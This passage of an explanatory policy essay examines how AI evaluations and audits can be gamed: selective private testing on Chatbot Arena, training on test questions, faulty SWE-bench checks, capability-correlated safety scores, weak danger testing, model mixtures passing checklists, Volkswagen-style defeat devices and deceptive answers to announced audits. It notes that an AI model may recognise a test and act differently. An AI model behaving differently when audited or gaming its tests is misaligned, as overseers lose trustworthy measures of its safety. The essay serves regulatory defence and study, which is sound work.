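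That objection is sound, but a version can also score well because it happens to suit the particular test. Suppose versions differ in general quality, in how well they suit the site's voters, and in luck, with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 5 points. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10² + 5²) = 15, so the best of 27 versions will score about 30 points above the average. About 13.3 of those points come from quality, 13.3 from suiting the voters and 3.3 from luck. Fresh votes from the same kind of voters would remove only the 3.3 points from luck. In a safety test, a version might suit the test by refusing exactly the phrasings it uses while being no more careful otherwise.

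The private testing is documented, and LMArena confirms that it allows it. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that the option is open to everyone, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. Developers also have an ordinary reason to compare several candidates before a launch. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply did not address the main problem, the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

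### Training on the test

A developer that runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives every request visitors send to that model, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. They trained models on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of contests on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, and one trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

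LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The study already cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and those on the main site. But a correlation across existing models may not hold once a developer trains for one of the two tests. The experiment is good evidence that training on the kind of questions a test uses can double a score, but weaker evidence about the effect on the main site's ranking.

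Test questions can also get into training data by accident. SWE-bench tests programming ability by giving a model a real bug from an open-source software project and running automated checks on its fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Two years later it stopped using the set and explained why in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

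OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs. The percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose ones its own model found hard, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the full set. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original human repair, probably because many developers train on the open-source projects the problems came from.

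These two flaws make high scores hard to interpret. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty check, even if that check would reject a correct repair the model worked out itself. Near the top of the scale, a better score may therefore reflect memory more than skill. If the set had been a test for dangerous hacking ability, the faulty checks would also have made some capable models look safer than they were.

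OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and has since audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of the rise may be real, since coding models were improving quickly, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

A developer can also raise a safety score by building a more capable model and doing no extra safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this problem was by running dozens of chat models through common safety benchmarks and calculating how closely the scores followed the models' general capabilities and training compute. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. "Safetywashing" means presenting such gains as progress in safety.

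If the correlation between general ability and scores on a test is 0.9, differences in general ability account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in scores. A developer that chose this test for its safety report could expect a better result with every new model. It might have chosen the test in good faith, because the test is called a safety test and other developers use it.

A higher safety score can still reflect a useful improvement when the score correlates strongly with capability. A more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes, which benefits its users whatever the cause. But the same model may also be better at helping an attacker, which the test doesn't measure. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as *Safetywashing* points out, because random scores wouldn't correlate with anything.

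The study covered chat models from 2024, so a regulator would need to repeat the calculation with current ones. The regulator could also use the correlation to correct scores for ability. If models as capable as the developer's usually score 85 on a test, a score of 90 suggests the developer did something extra for safety, and a score of 80 suggests it did less than other developers.

### Looking for danger with too little effort

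When a test measures a dangerous ability, a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards hopes for a low score, so it has a reason to run only a few attempts. The regulator wants to know the model's best result out of many attempts, because an attacker can try again after each failure and needs only one success.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A developer that tries once has a 5% chance of seeing a success. With ten attempts, the chance rises to about 40%, and with 60 it reaches about 95%. If every attempt failed, the developer could honestly report that the model "failed the task", whichever test it ran. A model may also do much better with good tools, more time or further training. A short test may simply reflect a tight schedule and a limited budget.

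### Targets in English hospitals

English health care offers clear evidence of what happens when authorities attach heavy penalties to a published measure. From 2001, the government gave each local health organization, or trust, a star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked public shame and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with what inspectors and auditors found.

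The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 5.3% did. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some reached only 40%, and by early 2003 the worst reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

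Some of the reported results were false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and their records showed a spike of calls at that point. Auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Other trusts met the target in ways that hurt patients. Some kept people waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Others cancelled operations while the government was measuring. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

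In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does. Nobody could determine what caused the gap, because the government never systematically audited the hospitals' figures. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and note that a cynic might see it as deliberate, since ministers also benefited from good results.

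Even so, they did not want to scrap the targets. The alternatives had well-known problems, and nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, though some of it certainly was. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland and found that the regime cut long waits for planned treatment. The reduction appeared in both published and unpublished data, though its size differed.

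In a later study of the four-hour target, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found a huge spike in patients leaving just before four hours, as one would expect from gaming. They compared actual waiting times with an estimate of what those times would have been without the target. Hospitals had admitted more patients, often apparently just to meet the target, and had spent about 5% more on inpatient care. But the patients affected also waited 21 minutes less on average, and 14% fewer of them died within 30 days. The version published in 2023 reports the same estimates.

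*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the research institute IFS, estimates that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Deaths fell most among patients with urgent conditions such as strokes, and did not fall more when hospitals had room to admit more people. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved the lives. The estimate assumes that staff didn't choose healthier patients to rush through. The researchers checked this against patients' recorded characteristics and found little difference, but they had no comparable hospitals without the target.

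The four-hour target could stay useful despite a good deal of gaming because waiting itself harms patients, so cutting waits reduces that harm whatever the hospital's motive. A safety test for AI would share this strength if it measured something close to the harm, such as how often hired attackers get dangerous instructions out of the product the public uses. To improve its score, a developer would have to make the product harder to attack. A test based on a fixed list of requests measures something further from the harm, and a developer can do well on it by training the model on those requests.

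### When two failing models make a pass

A regulator that sets several pass marks can run into trouble even if nobody is lucky and no questions leak. Suppose a service must score above 75 on each of two tests. Model A scores 95 and 60, and model B scores 60 and 95, so both fail. The developer then sells a service that sends each request to A or B at random. On average, the service scores

(95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5

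on both tests and passes, although the developer has improved neither model.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove a theorem that explains when this can happen. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator wants every developer that breaks the standard to expect at best to break even, so that it stays away, and every developer that meets the standard to expect a profit. A service's result distribution is the set of probabilities of the different test results it might produce. Under the theorem, a set of licences that achieves both aims exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex.

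The set of failing distributions is convex if any mixture of two of them also fails. It is closed if it includes its edge, so that a model exactly on the pass mark fails.

The reason for convexity takes one line of algebra. If a licence is worth L, which varies with the test results, its expected value to the mixed service is

E(mix) = ½E(A) + ½E(B)

where E(A) and E(B) are its expected values to a developer offering A or B alone. To keep A and B out, the regulator must make sure that neither of these exceeds the entry fee. Their average then can't exceed the fee either, so no licence can make it worthwhile to offer the mixture, which the pass marks say is compliant. The regulator has to let in a failing model or keep out a passing service. When the failing set is closed and convex, by contrast, there is always a licence that separates a compliant service from every failing one.

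A single model that scored 77.5 on both tests would get the same treatment as the mixture, and a regulator that sees only whether individual answers are right or wrong could not tell them apart. But the mixture may be less safe. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, an attacker can repeat a request until it reaches the weaker model. Against that attacker, the mixture is at best 60% reliable, while the single model remains 77.5% reliable.

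The theorem is a problem for checklists. A developer that must pass every item fails if it fails any one of them, so the set of failing results is the union of the sets that fail each item, and that union usually isn't convex. Rules about the worst-served group have the same problem. If the two tests are replaced with the same test in English and Hindi, a rule that the lower score must exceed 75 is the same as the earlier rule, because both scores must exceed 75.

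A cautious regulator could also reject any scores that a developer could produce by mixing failing models. This keeps out every non-compliant developer, but it also rejects compliant models. Suppose a model must score above 75 on each of two tests. One model that scores 100 and 75 fails, and so does another that scores 75 and 100. Their even mixture scores 87.5 on both, so the regulator must reject that too. A service would then need an average above 87.5 to pass, and a single compliant model that scores 85 on both tests would fail. With ten tests and the same pass mark, the average would have to be above 97.5.

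*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* also suggests replacing the worst score with a weighted average, which does produce a convex set but lets a strong result make up for a weak one.

| Service | Above 75 on each test | Average above 75 | Average above 87.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (95 and 60) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Even mixture of A and B (77.5 and 77.5) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Single model (85 and 85) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
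| Single model (90 and 90) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In a simulation, the researchers mixed three forbidden result distributions in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each of the three separately gave it a licence, while one that tested it against all their possible mixtures didn't. So far this behaviour has only been modelled, and existing AI laws have no licences of this kind. The theorem rules out only a perfect result for every conceivable developer, so a checklist could still work well enough if few developers would bother to mix models. It also assumes that the regulator sees only outputs, whereas a regulator that could find out which models a service uses could test each one.

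### Making scores harder to inflate

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against training on a test. Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. Similarly, a developer would know that a regulator will test for help with biological weapons, but not which questions it will ask.

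Chatbot Arena shows a practical weakness of secret tests. If the regulator sends its questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can see all of them after the first test. To keep them secret, the regulator would have to use each question only once or run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor. Rotating the questions makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Keeping some old questions in each test makes that comparison easier and reveals memorization. A model that gets 95% of the old questions right and 80% of equally hard new ones has probably seen the old ones.

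Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop developers from raising their scores through repeated attempts. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions each developer can test at a time, for example to three. In the earlier refusal test, a limit of three attempts would cut the 97% model's chance of passing from 70% to 12%. Requiring a report on every test would be impractical because developers test constantly while building a model, and banning private tests would mean they found faults later. A regulator could instead require developers to report every run of the official test, and then retest the final version on fresh questions.

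The licence model suggests charging for each attempt. In one of its experiments, the entry fee is 15 and the most valuable licence is worth 250. Suppose a pass in the refusal test earned that licence. With a 4.35% chance of passing, the weak model's developer would expect to win about 11 from an attempt that costs 15, so it wouldn't try. If one fee covered all 27 attempts, the developer would expect to win about 175. A fee per attempt would burden an honest developer less, because a model that is clearly good enough usually passes the first time.

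Under pre-registration, a developer tells the regulator before testing which tests it will run, how many attempts it will make and what result would count as dangerous. This prevents it from choosing the tests after seeing the scores, but unless the regulator can also see the computer logs, the developer could still run everything privately first and register only the tests that went well. Developers would also need some freedom to depart from the plan, because faults in a test can go unnoticed. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified only after people had used the test for a long time. A developer that discovers a broken test halfway through should be able to drop it and explain why.

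The regulator needs to set a minimum effort for tests of dangerous abilities, such as at least 60 attempts at each task, access to suitable tools, and a certain amount of specialists' time. But a developer then has a reason to meet the minimum and stop, and 60 careless attempts may find less than ten well-designed ones. A better check might be to give the testers a model known to have a dangerous ability and see how often they find it, which would directly measure how thorough the testing is.

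Finally, a regulator can compare measures that are hard to manipulate in the same way. The English patient survey raised doubts about the official waiting times because hospitals didn't write the patients' answers. For AI, a regulator might compare refusal scores with incident reports, attacks by outside researchers and complaints from users. Giving each of these its own pass mark would lengthen the checklist and bring back the problem of mixtures. Bevan and Hood quote an older study that calls most indicators "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they raise questions instead of giving answers. If a regulator used the measures that way, a large gap between a developer's test score and its incident record would be a reason to send inspectors, not an automatic fail.

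## Behaving differently when audited

Inspectors can report only what they see during an audit. A developer could show them a safer version of its model than the one its customers use, or take more care during audits than between them. Researchers have measured both kinds of behaviour in older industries. So far, they appear to have modelled both among developers of general-purpose AI, but not to have documented either.

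### Volkswagen's test software

Regulators certify a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues instead put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two were Volkswagens and one was a BMW, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The team measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, on five routes through cities, along highways and up and down mountains. The two Volkswagens also went through the standard test at a state laboratory.

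| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the mountains |

The limit was about 0.043 g/km, so the first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

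A car can emit more NOx on the road than in the laboratory without cheating. Steep roads make an engine work harder than the laboratory test does, and even the BMW exceeded the limit on them. But the Volkswagens also exceeded it on city streets and highways. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than engines started cold, as in the laboratory test.

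The measurements couldn't show why the cars behaved differently. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator (CARB), describes how the study led the state and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to investigate. In September 2015, after they demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted installing software to defeat the test. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, then turned the emission controls fully on.

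According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States. Those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. The company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that Volkswagen's software had fooled the EPA for seven years. A week after accusing the company, the agency changed its testing methods. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers that the EPA might test any vehicle in conditions typical of normal driving, and reminded them that they had to supply production vehicles on request. An EPA official refused to describe the new tests to carmakers, saying "They don't need to know" (Good Morning America, *EPA expands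 emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*).

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The EPA's own air monitors had a more predictable weakness, because the agency lets many sites measure only every sixth day and publishes the dates before the year begins. It allows this schedule because daily monitoring costs more. By the EPA's 1993 estimates, measuring fine particles at one site costs about $41,000 a year with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring every sixth day.

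*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used a satellite to measure pollution on the other five days. At about 10:30 each morning, the satellite measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. Between 2001 and 2013, it recorded 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones in the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

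The schedule almost certainly caused this gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

The gap was also largest when a high reading would have had the most serious consequences. It exceeded 7% after a month when a county's particle level was above the annual limit, and it was close to zero after a month of clean air. If a 7% gap lasted all year at ground level, a county whose air averaged 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6, below the limit of 15 at the time.

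Zou couldn't observe individual factories, but found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. They are legal and clean the air for a day, so they made monitored days less typical without anyone needing to falsify a reading. The monitoring schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which is probably too few to explain the whole gap.

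The gap was under 0.3% around sites that measured every third day, and Zou couldn't distinguish it from zero. Doubling the frequency may therefore remove most of the problem, although Zou found a significant gap where these sites had no daily monitor nearby.

A local government can also avoid a bad reading by not monitoring when it expects pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for monitors that stopped working when the local government's own forecasts predicted bad air. They found that the sampling rate at one monitor in Jersey City was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. Ordinary breakdowns shouldn't follow the forecast so closely.

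### Announced audits through a public interface

Auditors often study an AI system by sending it questions and analysing the answers. If the company can recognise the auditor's questions, it can answer them differently and leave its product unchanged. Recognising them is easy when the auditor announces the audit, uses a registered account or sends all the questions at once. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) notes that current practice requires auditors to notify companies in advance.

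A company may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and the rules let the approval rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. The model approves 56% of the men and 50% of the women. If the lender changes two of the women's rejections to approvals, their rate rises by 2/200, or one point, and the lender passes. In general, the number of changes it needs is at least

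m = (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

This formula comes from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), which also recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This is a press report based on company documents, not a finding by a court or regulator. Regulators want companies to delete scam advertisements, but these deletions would have made the advertisements that regulators could find unrepresentative of the rest.

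A mismatch between an audit and ordinary use isn't proof of deception either. Companies often change their systems. Facebook, for example, changed its recommendation algorithm during a study of its effects in 2020. An auditor who doesn't know which version produced each answer can't tell a routine update from a version made for the audit.

### What private knowledge adds

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a set of cases whose right answers it already knows. The auditor can then check whether the company's answers are fair, meaning that both groups have the same approval rate, and plausible, meaning that they contain no more errors than a reasonable model would make. A company that changes many answers to look fair will usually add errors.

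The check fails if the company knows what the auditor will regard as plausible. Some set of answers must be both fair and plausible, or the auditor could condemn the company without an audit. A company that knows the auditor's standard can look for such a set and submit it, so the auditor has to keep its cases private.

Even when the auditor's cases are private, a company can hide a considerable gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 cases, half from each group, and honest models get between 10% and 20% of them wrong. To avoid accusing an honest company, the auditor objects only to more than 200 errors. A company whose real model makes 120 errors can then change 80 answers without drawing an objection, even if every change adds an error. Each change moves one group's approval rate by 1/500, so 80 changes can hide a gap of 16 percentage points.

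The experiments gave similar figures. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from census data and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. A company could hide 10 to 20 points of difference between groups, which was usually the model's whole gap. When they increased the number of audited cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero for smiles, but not in the three other settings they plotted. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models make similar numbers of errors and the auditor can set a tight limit, but honest models differ more on harder tasks.

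The auditor's cases don't help detect manipulation if their correct answers show no gap between the groups. Making the company's answers fairer then brings them closer to the correct ones, so the manipulated answers look more plausible than the model's real ones. A company can also use the same methods to repair a model or to fake a repair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues produced their deceptive answers by applying four standard fairness techniques to the audit answers alone. An auditor could not tell from those answers whether a company had also applied such a technique to its product.

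### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues try to stop the company from knowing which answers the auditor will examine. Their audit has four steps.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the complete set, so that it can't change an answer later.
3. The auditor picks a random sample and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing to its owner which ones.
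4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups in its sample, and compares a few answers with ones it has obtained separately, for example by using the public product as an ordinary customer.

The comparisons in the last step are what catch a cheat. If the company has changed m of the N answers on the list, the auditor has k check cases, and each has a chance q of going unrecognised by the company, then

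chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k

Hiding the sample raises m, because the company must make the whole list look fair enough for almost any sample to pass. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability 1 − δ if it changes

m = (g + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × M

answers. Here g is the part of the gap it has to hide, n is the size of the smaller group in the sample, and M is the size of that group on the whole list. The square root is a safety margin for the company, which has to allow for an unlucky sample.

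In one test, Godinot and colleagues used data on whether American defendants would reoffend. The model's gap between racial groups was 16.4 points, and the company wanted to hide half of it. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to change 39 answers, or 2.8%. If the same number of audit cases were hidden in a list of 2,778, they calculate that the company would change 156 answers, or 5.6% of the list. With 50 check cases, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the chance of detecting the changes rises from 68% in the ordinary audit to 90% in the hidden one.

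The 90% is probably too high. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a company might need fewer. In this test, the formula would have the company aim 11.3 points below a tolerance of 8.2 points, which is impossible, so Godinot and colleagues assumed that the company would remove the gap completely. The same happened in the other six settings they tested. A company content with an 80% chance of passing could stop much sooner. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that 94 changes would be enough, and that 50 check cases would then catch the company about 75% of the time. Hiding the sample would still help, but less than the published figures suggest.

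The cryptography takes little computing time. Fetching one answer takes about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one, so fetching the 1,389 answers in the example from a small database would take under two seconds. The company also has to answer more questions than the auditor samples, twice as many in these tests. It doesn't have to alter its model, and the auditor learns no more answers than it would in an ordinary audit.

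The method works poorly when one group is small. In a test on hate speech, the smallest language group made up 8% of the list, and even with 50 check cases the auditor caught the company less than 3% of the time. Hiding the sample also doesn't prevent a company from answering the entire list with a special model. Only the check cases can reveal that, so the auditor still needs some independent way to see what customers get.

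### From classifiers to general-purpose models

Both sets of results concern classifiers, which choose between fixed answers such as "approve" and "reject". A general-purpose model writes text, so someone must first decide which replies count as the same answer. A chatbot may also word its reply differently each time, or refuse a request once and later accept it. A single mismatch between the audited and public answers would then prove very little, so the auditor would have to compare how often each answer occurs in the audit and in public use.

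Suppose a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests in an audit and 94% when the auditor poses as a customer. With 1,000 requests in each setting, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.8 points, so the 3-point gap is good evidence of a real difference. With 100 requests in each, chance could easily produce a difference of 5 points.

The list of cases is a harder problem. An auditor can agree with a lender on a list of realistic loan applications, but no list covers everything people ask a chatbot. A model that works on its own for hours can't answer in advance, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger method in which the model answers encrypted questions from the auditor that the company can't read. This would remove the need for a list, but it takes far more computation, even for much smaller models.

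The auditor would also need a different kind of private knowledge, because there may be no correct answers to check the model's answers against. Comparing a model with equally capable ones can correct its safety score for general ability, and could also help expose deception. If most equally capable models solve 60 of 100 hacking problems and a new one solves 20, the developer may have held back its best version, or may just have trained the model to be safer.

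### Auditing some rounds and not others

Even an auditor who sees the real product usually sees it only some of the time. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. Each round represents one of the six-monthly reports that the EU requires from large online platforms, so the simulation covers six years. The figure is a rate between 0 and 1. For an AI developer, it might be the share of harmful requests that its model refuses.

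The benchmark is synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose values to expose each weakness and did not fit them to any company's data. They also did not specify costs or rewards or solve for an equilibrium, so their results show which audits catch which tricks, but not which tricks a company would choose.

In an audited round, the auditor learns the true rate and flags the report if

|reported rate − true rate| > ε + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

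where p is the reported rate, n is the number of cases behind it, and ε is any extra tolerance the regulator allows, here zero. The square root allows for chance, since a rate based on few cases can be wrong by accident. With 1.96 in front of it, the rule wrongly flags about one honest report in 20.

At a reported rate of 0.5 with 1,000 cases, the tolerance is

1.96 × √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.031

and with 100 cases it is

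1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098

If a company reports a rate of 0.50 when the true rate is 0.45, the auditor flags the misstatement only if the report is based on more than about 385 cases. The auditor would therefore flag a report based on 1,000 cases but accept one based on 100.

The tolerance is narrower near the ends of the scale, but small misstatements matter more there. A developer that reports refusing 98% of harmful requests when the true figure is 96% halves its apparent failure rate. The tolerance is 0.9 points with 1,000 cases and 2.7 points with 100, so again only the larger sample reveals the misstatement.

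A company can therefore get away with misstating its figures by doing so only in rounds that nobody audits, or by basing its reports on too few cases. Burnat and Davidson prove that when the audit schedule is fixed and known, one of these methods always works against this rule for misstatements between the two tolerances. Auditing every round prevents the first method, but doesn't stop the company from using too few cases.

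They tried five audit policies against several kinds of company. The table gives the average number of rounds before an audit caught a misstatement of 0.05.

| Audit policy | Misstates every round | Misstates only unaudited rounds | Misstates every round, using 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never caught | Never caught |
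| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never caught | Never caught |
| Every third round, with at least 500 cases | 2.0 | Never caught | 2.0 |
| Two scheduled audits, then every round after a gap above 0.04 | 4.0 | Never caught | Never caught |

No policy caught a company that knew the audit dates and behaved well on those days. Escalation didn't help, because the scheduled audits found nothing to escalate. Picking the dates at random didn't help either, because the auditor announced them.

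Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates private. A company that misstated every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed four audit dates and behaved well only on those was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds.

Keeping audit dates private is much less effective against a company that cheats only once. If the auditor picks four of the 12 rounds, a company that misstates one round has a two-thirds chance of avoiding detection. That chance falls to 42% with two misstated rounds and 14% with four. Zou's results suggest that occasional cheating is realistic, since the gap in air quality appeared mainly when a county was close to breaking the limit.

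Escalation did reduce the total amount of misreporting. With 1,000 cases, a misstatement of 0.05 affects 50 cases in each unaudited round. Auditing every third round left eight rounds unaudited, for a total of 400 misreported cases, while escalation left only the first four unaudited, for a total of 200. But in the simulation, the company keeps cheating after the auditor catches it. If it corrected its figures as soon as it was caught, auditing every third round would leave 100 misreported cases and escalation would still leave 200, because its first audit comes later.

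### Audits that are hard to prepare for

Random audit dates deter cheating only if the developer doesn't know them in advance, but keeping them secret also makes the auditor harder to check. An auditor could draw the year's dates by lot and leave a sealed copy with a third party, so that the developer could later confirm that the auditor hadn't picked them to suit itself. Since a developer may need to cheat only around a launch, the regulator should test every major release and add random dates in between. Tests can be run remotely without an appointment, though visits to secure premises usually require one. The dates would matter less if an evaluator were embedded in the company with continuing access.

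The minimum sample size should depend on the smallest misstatement the regulator wants to catch. For a misstatement of 0.05 at a rate of 0.5, 385 cases are enough for a single audit. But over four audits, the rule would have about a 19% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company at least once. Burnat and Davidson's correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.5, and the minimum to about 625 cases. Their floor of 500 cases would then be too low to catch a misstatement of that size if a company supplied no more than the floor.

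Some samples are small for good reasons, for example because few customers use a model in a particular language. For such groups, a regulator could combine several rounds instead of treating each small sample as a violation. Eight audits of 100 cases have a combined tolerance of about 0.035, so together they would expose the misstatement of 0.05 that each one misses. Combining rounds would also fix a weakness in the escalation policy. In the simulation, the company with small samples triggered extra audits, but the auditor judged each one separately and accepted them all.

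Regulators also need a rule for missing data, or a developer could skip the reports that would look worst. Zou explained on Resources Radio that when too many readings from a power plant are missing, the US Acid Rain Program fills the gaps with the highest recent value. Plants then gain nothing by switching off a monitor, and compliance is very high. An AI regulator could likewise assume that an unreported month was as bad as the worst recent one, with an exception for failures that the developer reports promptly and can document.

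After a discrepancy, the regulator should begin with an inquiry, and ask for larger samples as well as more frequent audits.

A regulator can compare the audited model with the deployed one by testing the product under ordinary conditions, as Thompson and colleagues did. Its staff could buy access through normal customer accounts and send the same kinds of request as the auditor. Developers might recognise typical test questions from any account, so the staff would need to write requests that look like those of real customers. They would also need legal protection, since many of the requests would break the developer's terms of use.

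Finally, the developer could offer evidence that the audited model is the one it sells by giving the auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's files and keeping a daily log of the fingerprints of the models customers used. A matching fingerprint shows that the files are identical, but even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, and it doesn't cover separate filters or hidden instructions unless the developer includes them. An outsider also can't tell from the log which files produced a given answer.

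Godinot and colleagues review two technologies that might help with this. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its model, such as that it produced a particular answer, without revealing the model, but they can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware can attest to what software it is running, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer. The fingerprint in their own audit is more limited. It shows that the company didn't change its answers after submitting them, but not that the answers came from the deployed model.

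Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so proof that the software was identical wouldn't have exposed the company's cheating on emissions tests. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently without any change to its files, so a regulator would still have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

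## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who uses a large sample and arrives unannounced can still mislead by writing what the client wants to read. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Illinois will use the same arrangement for AI developers from 2028.

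Nobody appears to have documented an auditor being lenient with an AI developer. Such leniency is well documented in older industries, and one experiment measured how much it fell when someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

### Why a hired auditor may be lenient

Suppose an audit firm would earn $9 million in future profit if it kept a client. A critical report would cut its chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%, for an expected loss of 0.4 × $9 million, or $3.6 million. If the firm were lenient instead, it would have a 2% chance of getting caught and losing $50 million in business, for an expected loss of $1 million. The firm therefore expects to make more money by being lenient. Even if no firm does this calculation, those that please their clients keep them and end up with most of the work over the years.

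Shopping around can produce a lenient report even when every auditor is honest. Say that a developer's safety work is inadequate, and that each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of judging it good enough. A developer that can sound out all five and hire the most favourable has a chance of

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

of finding one who will pass it.

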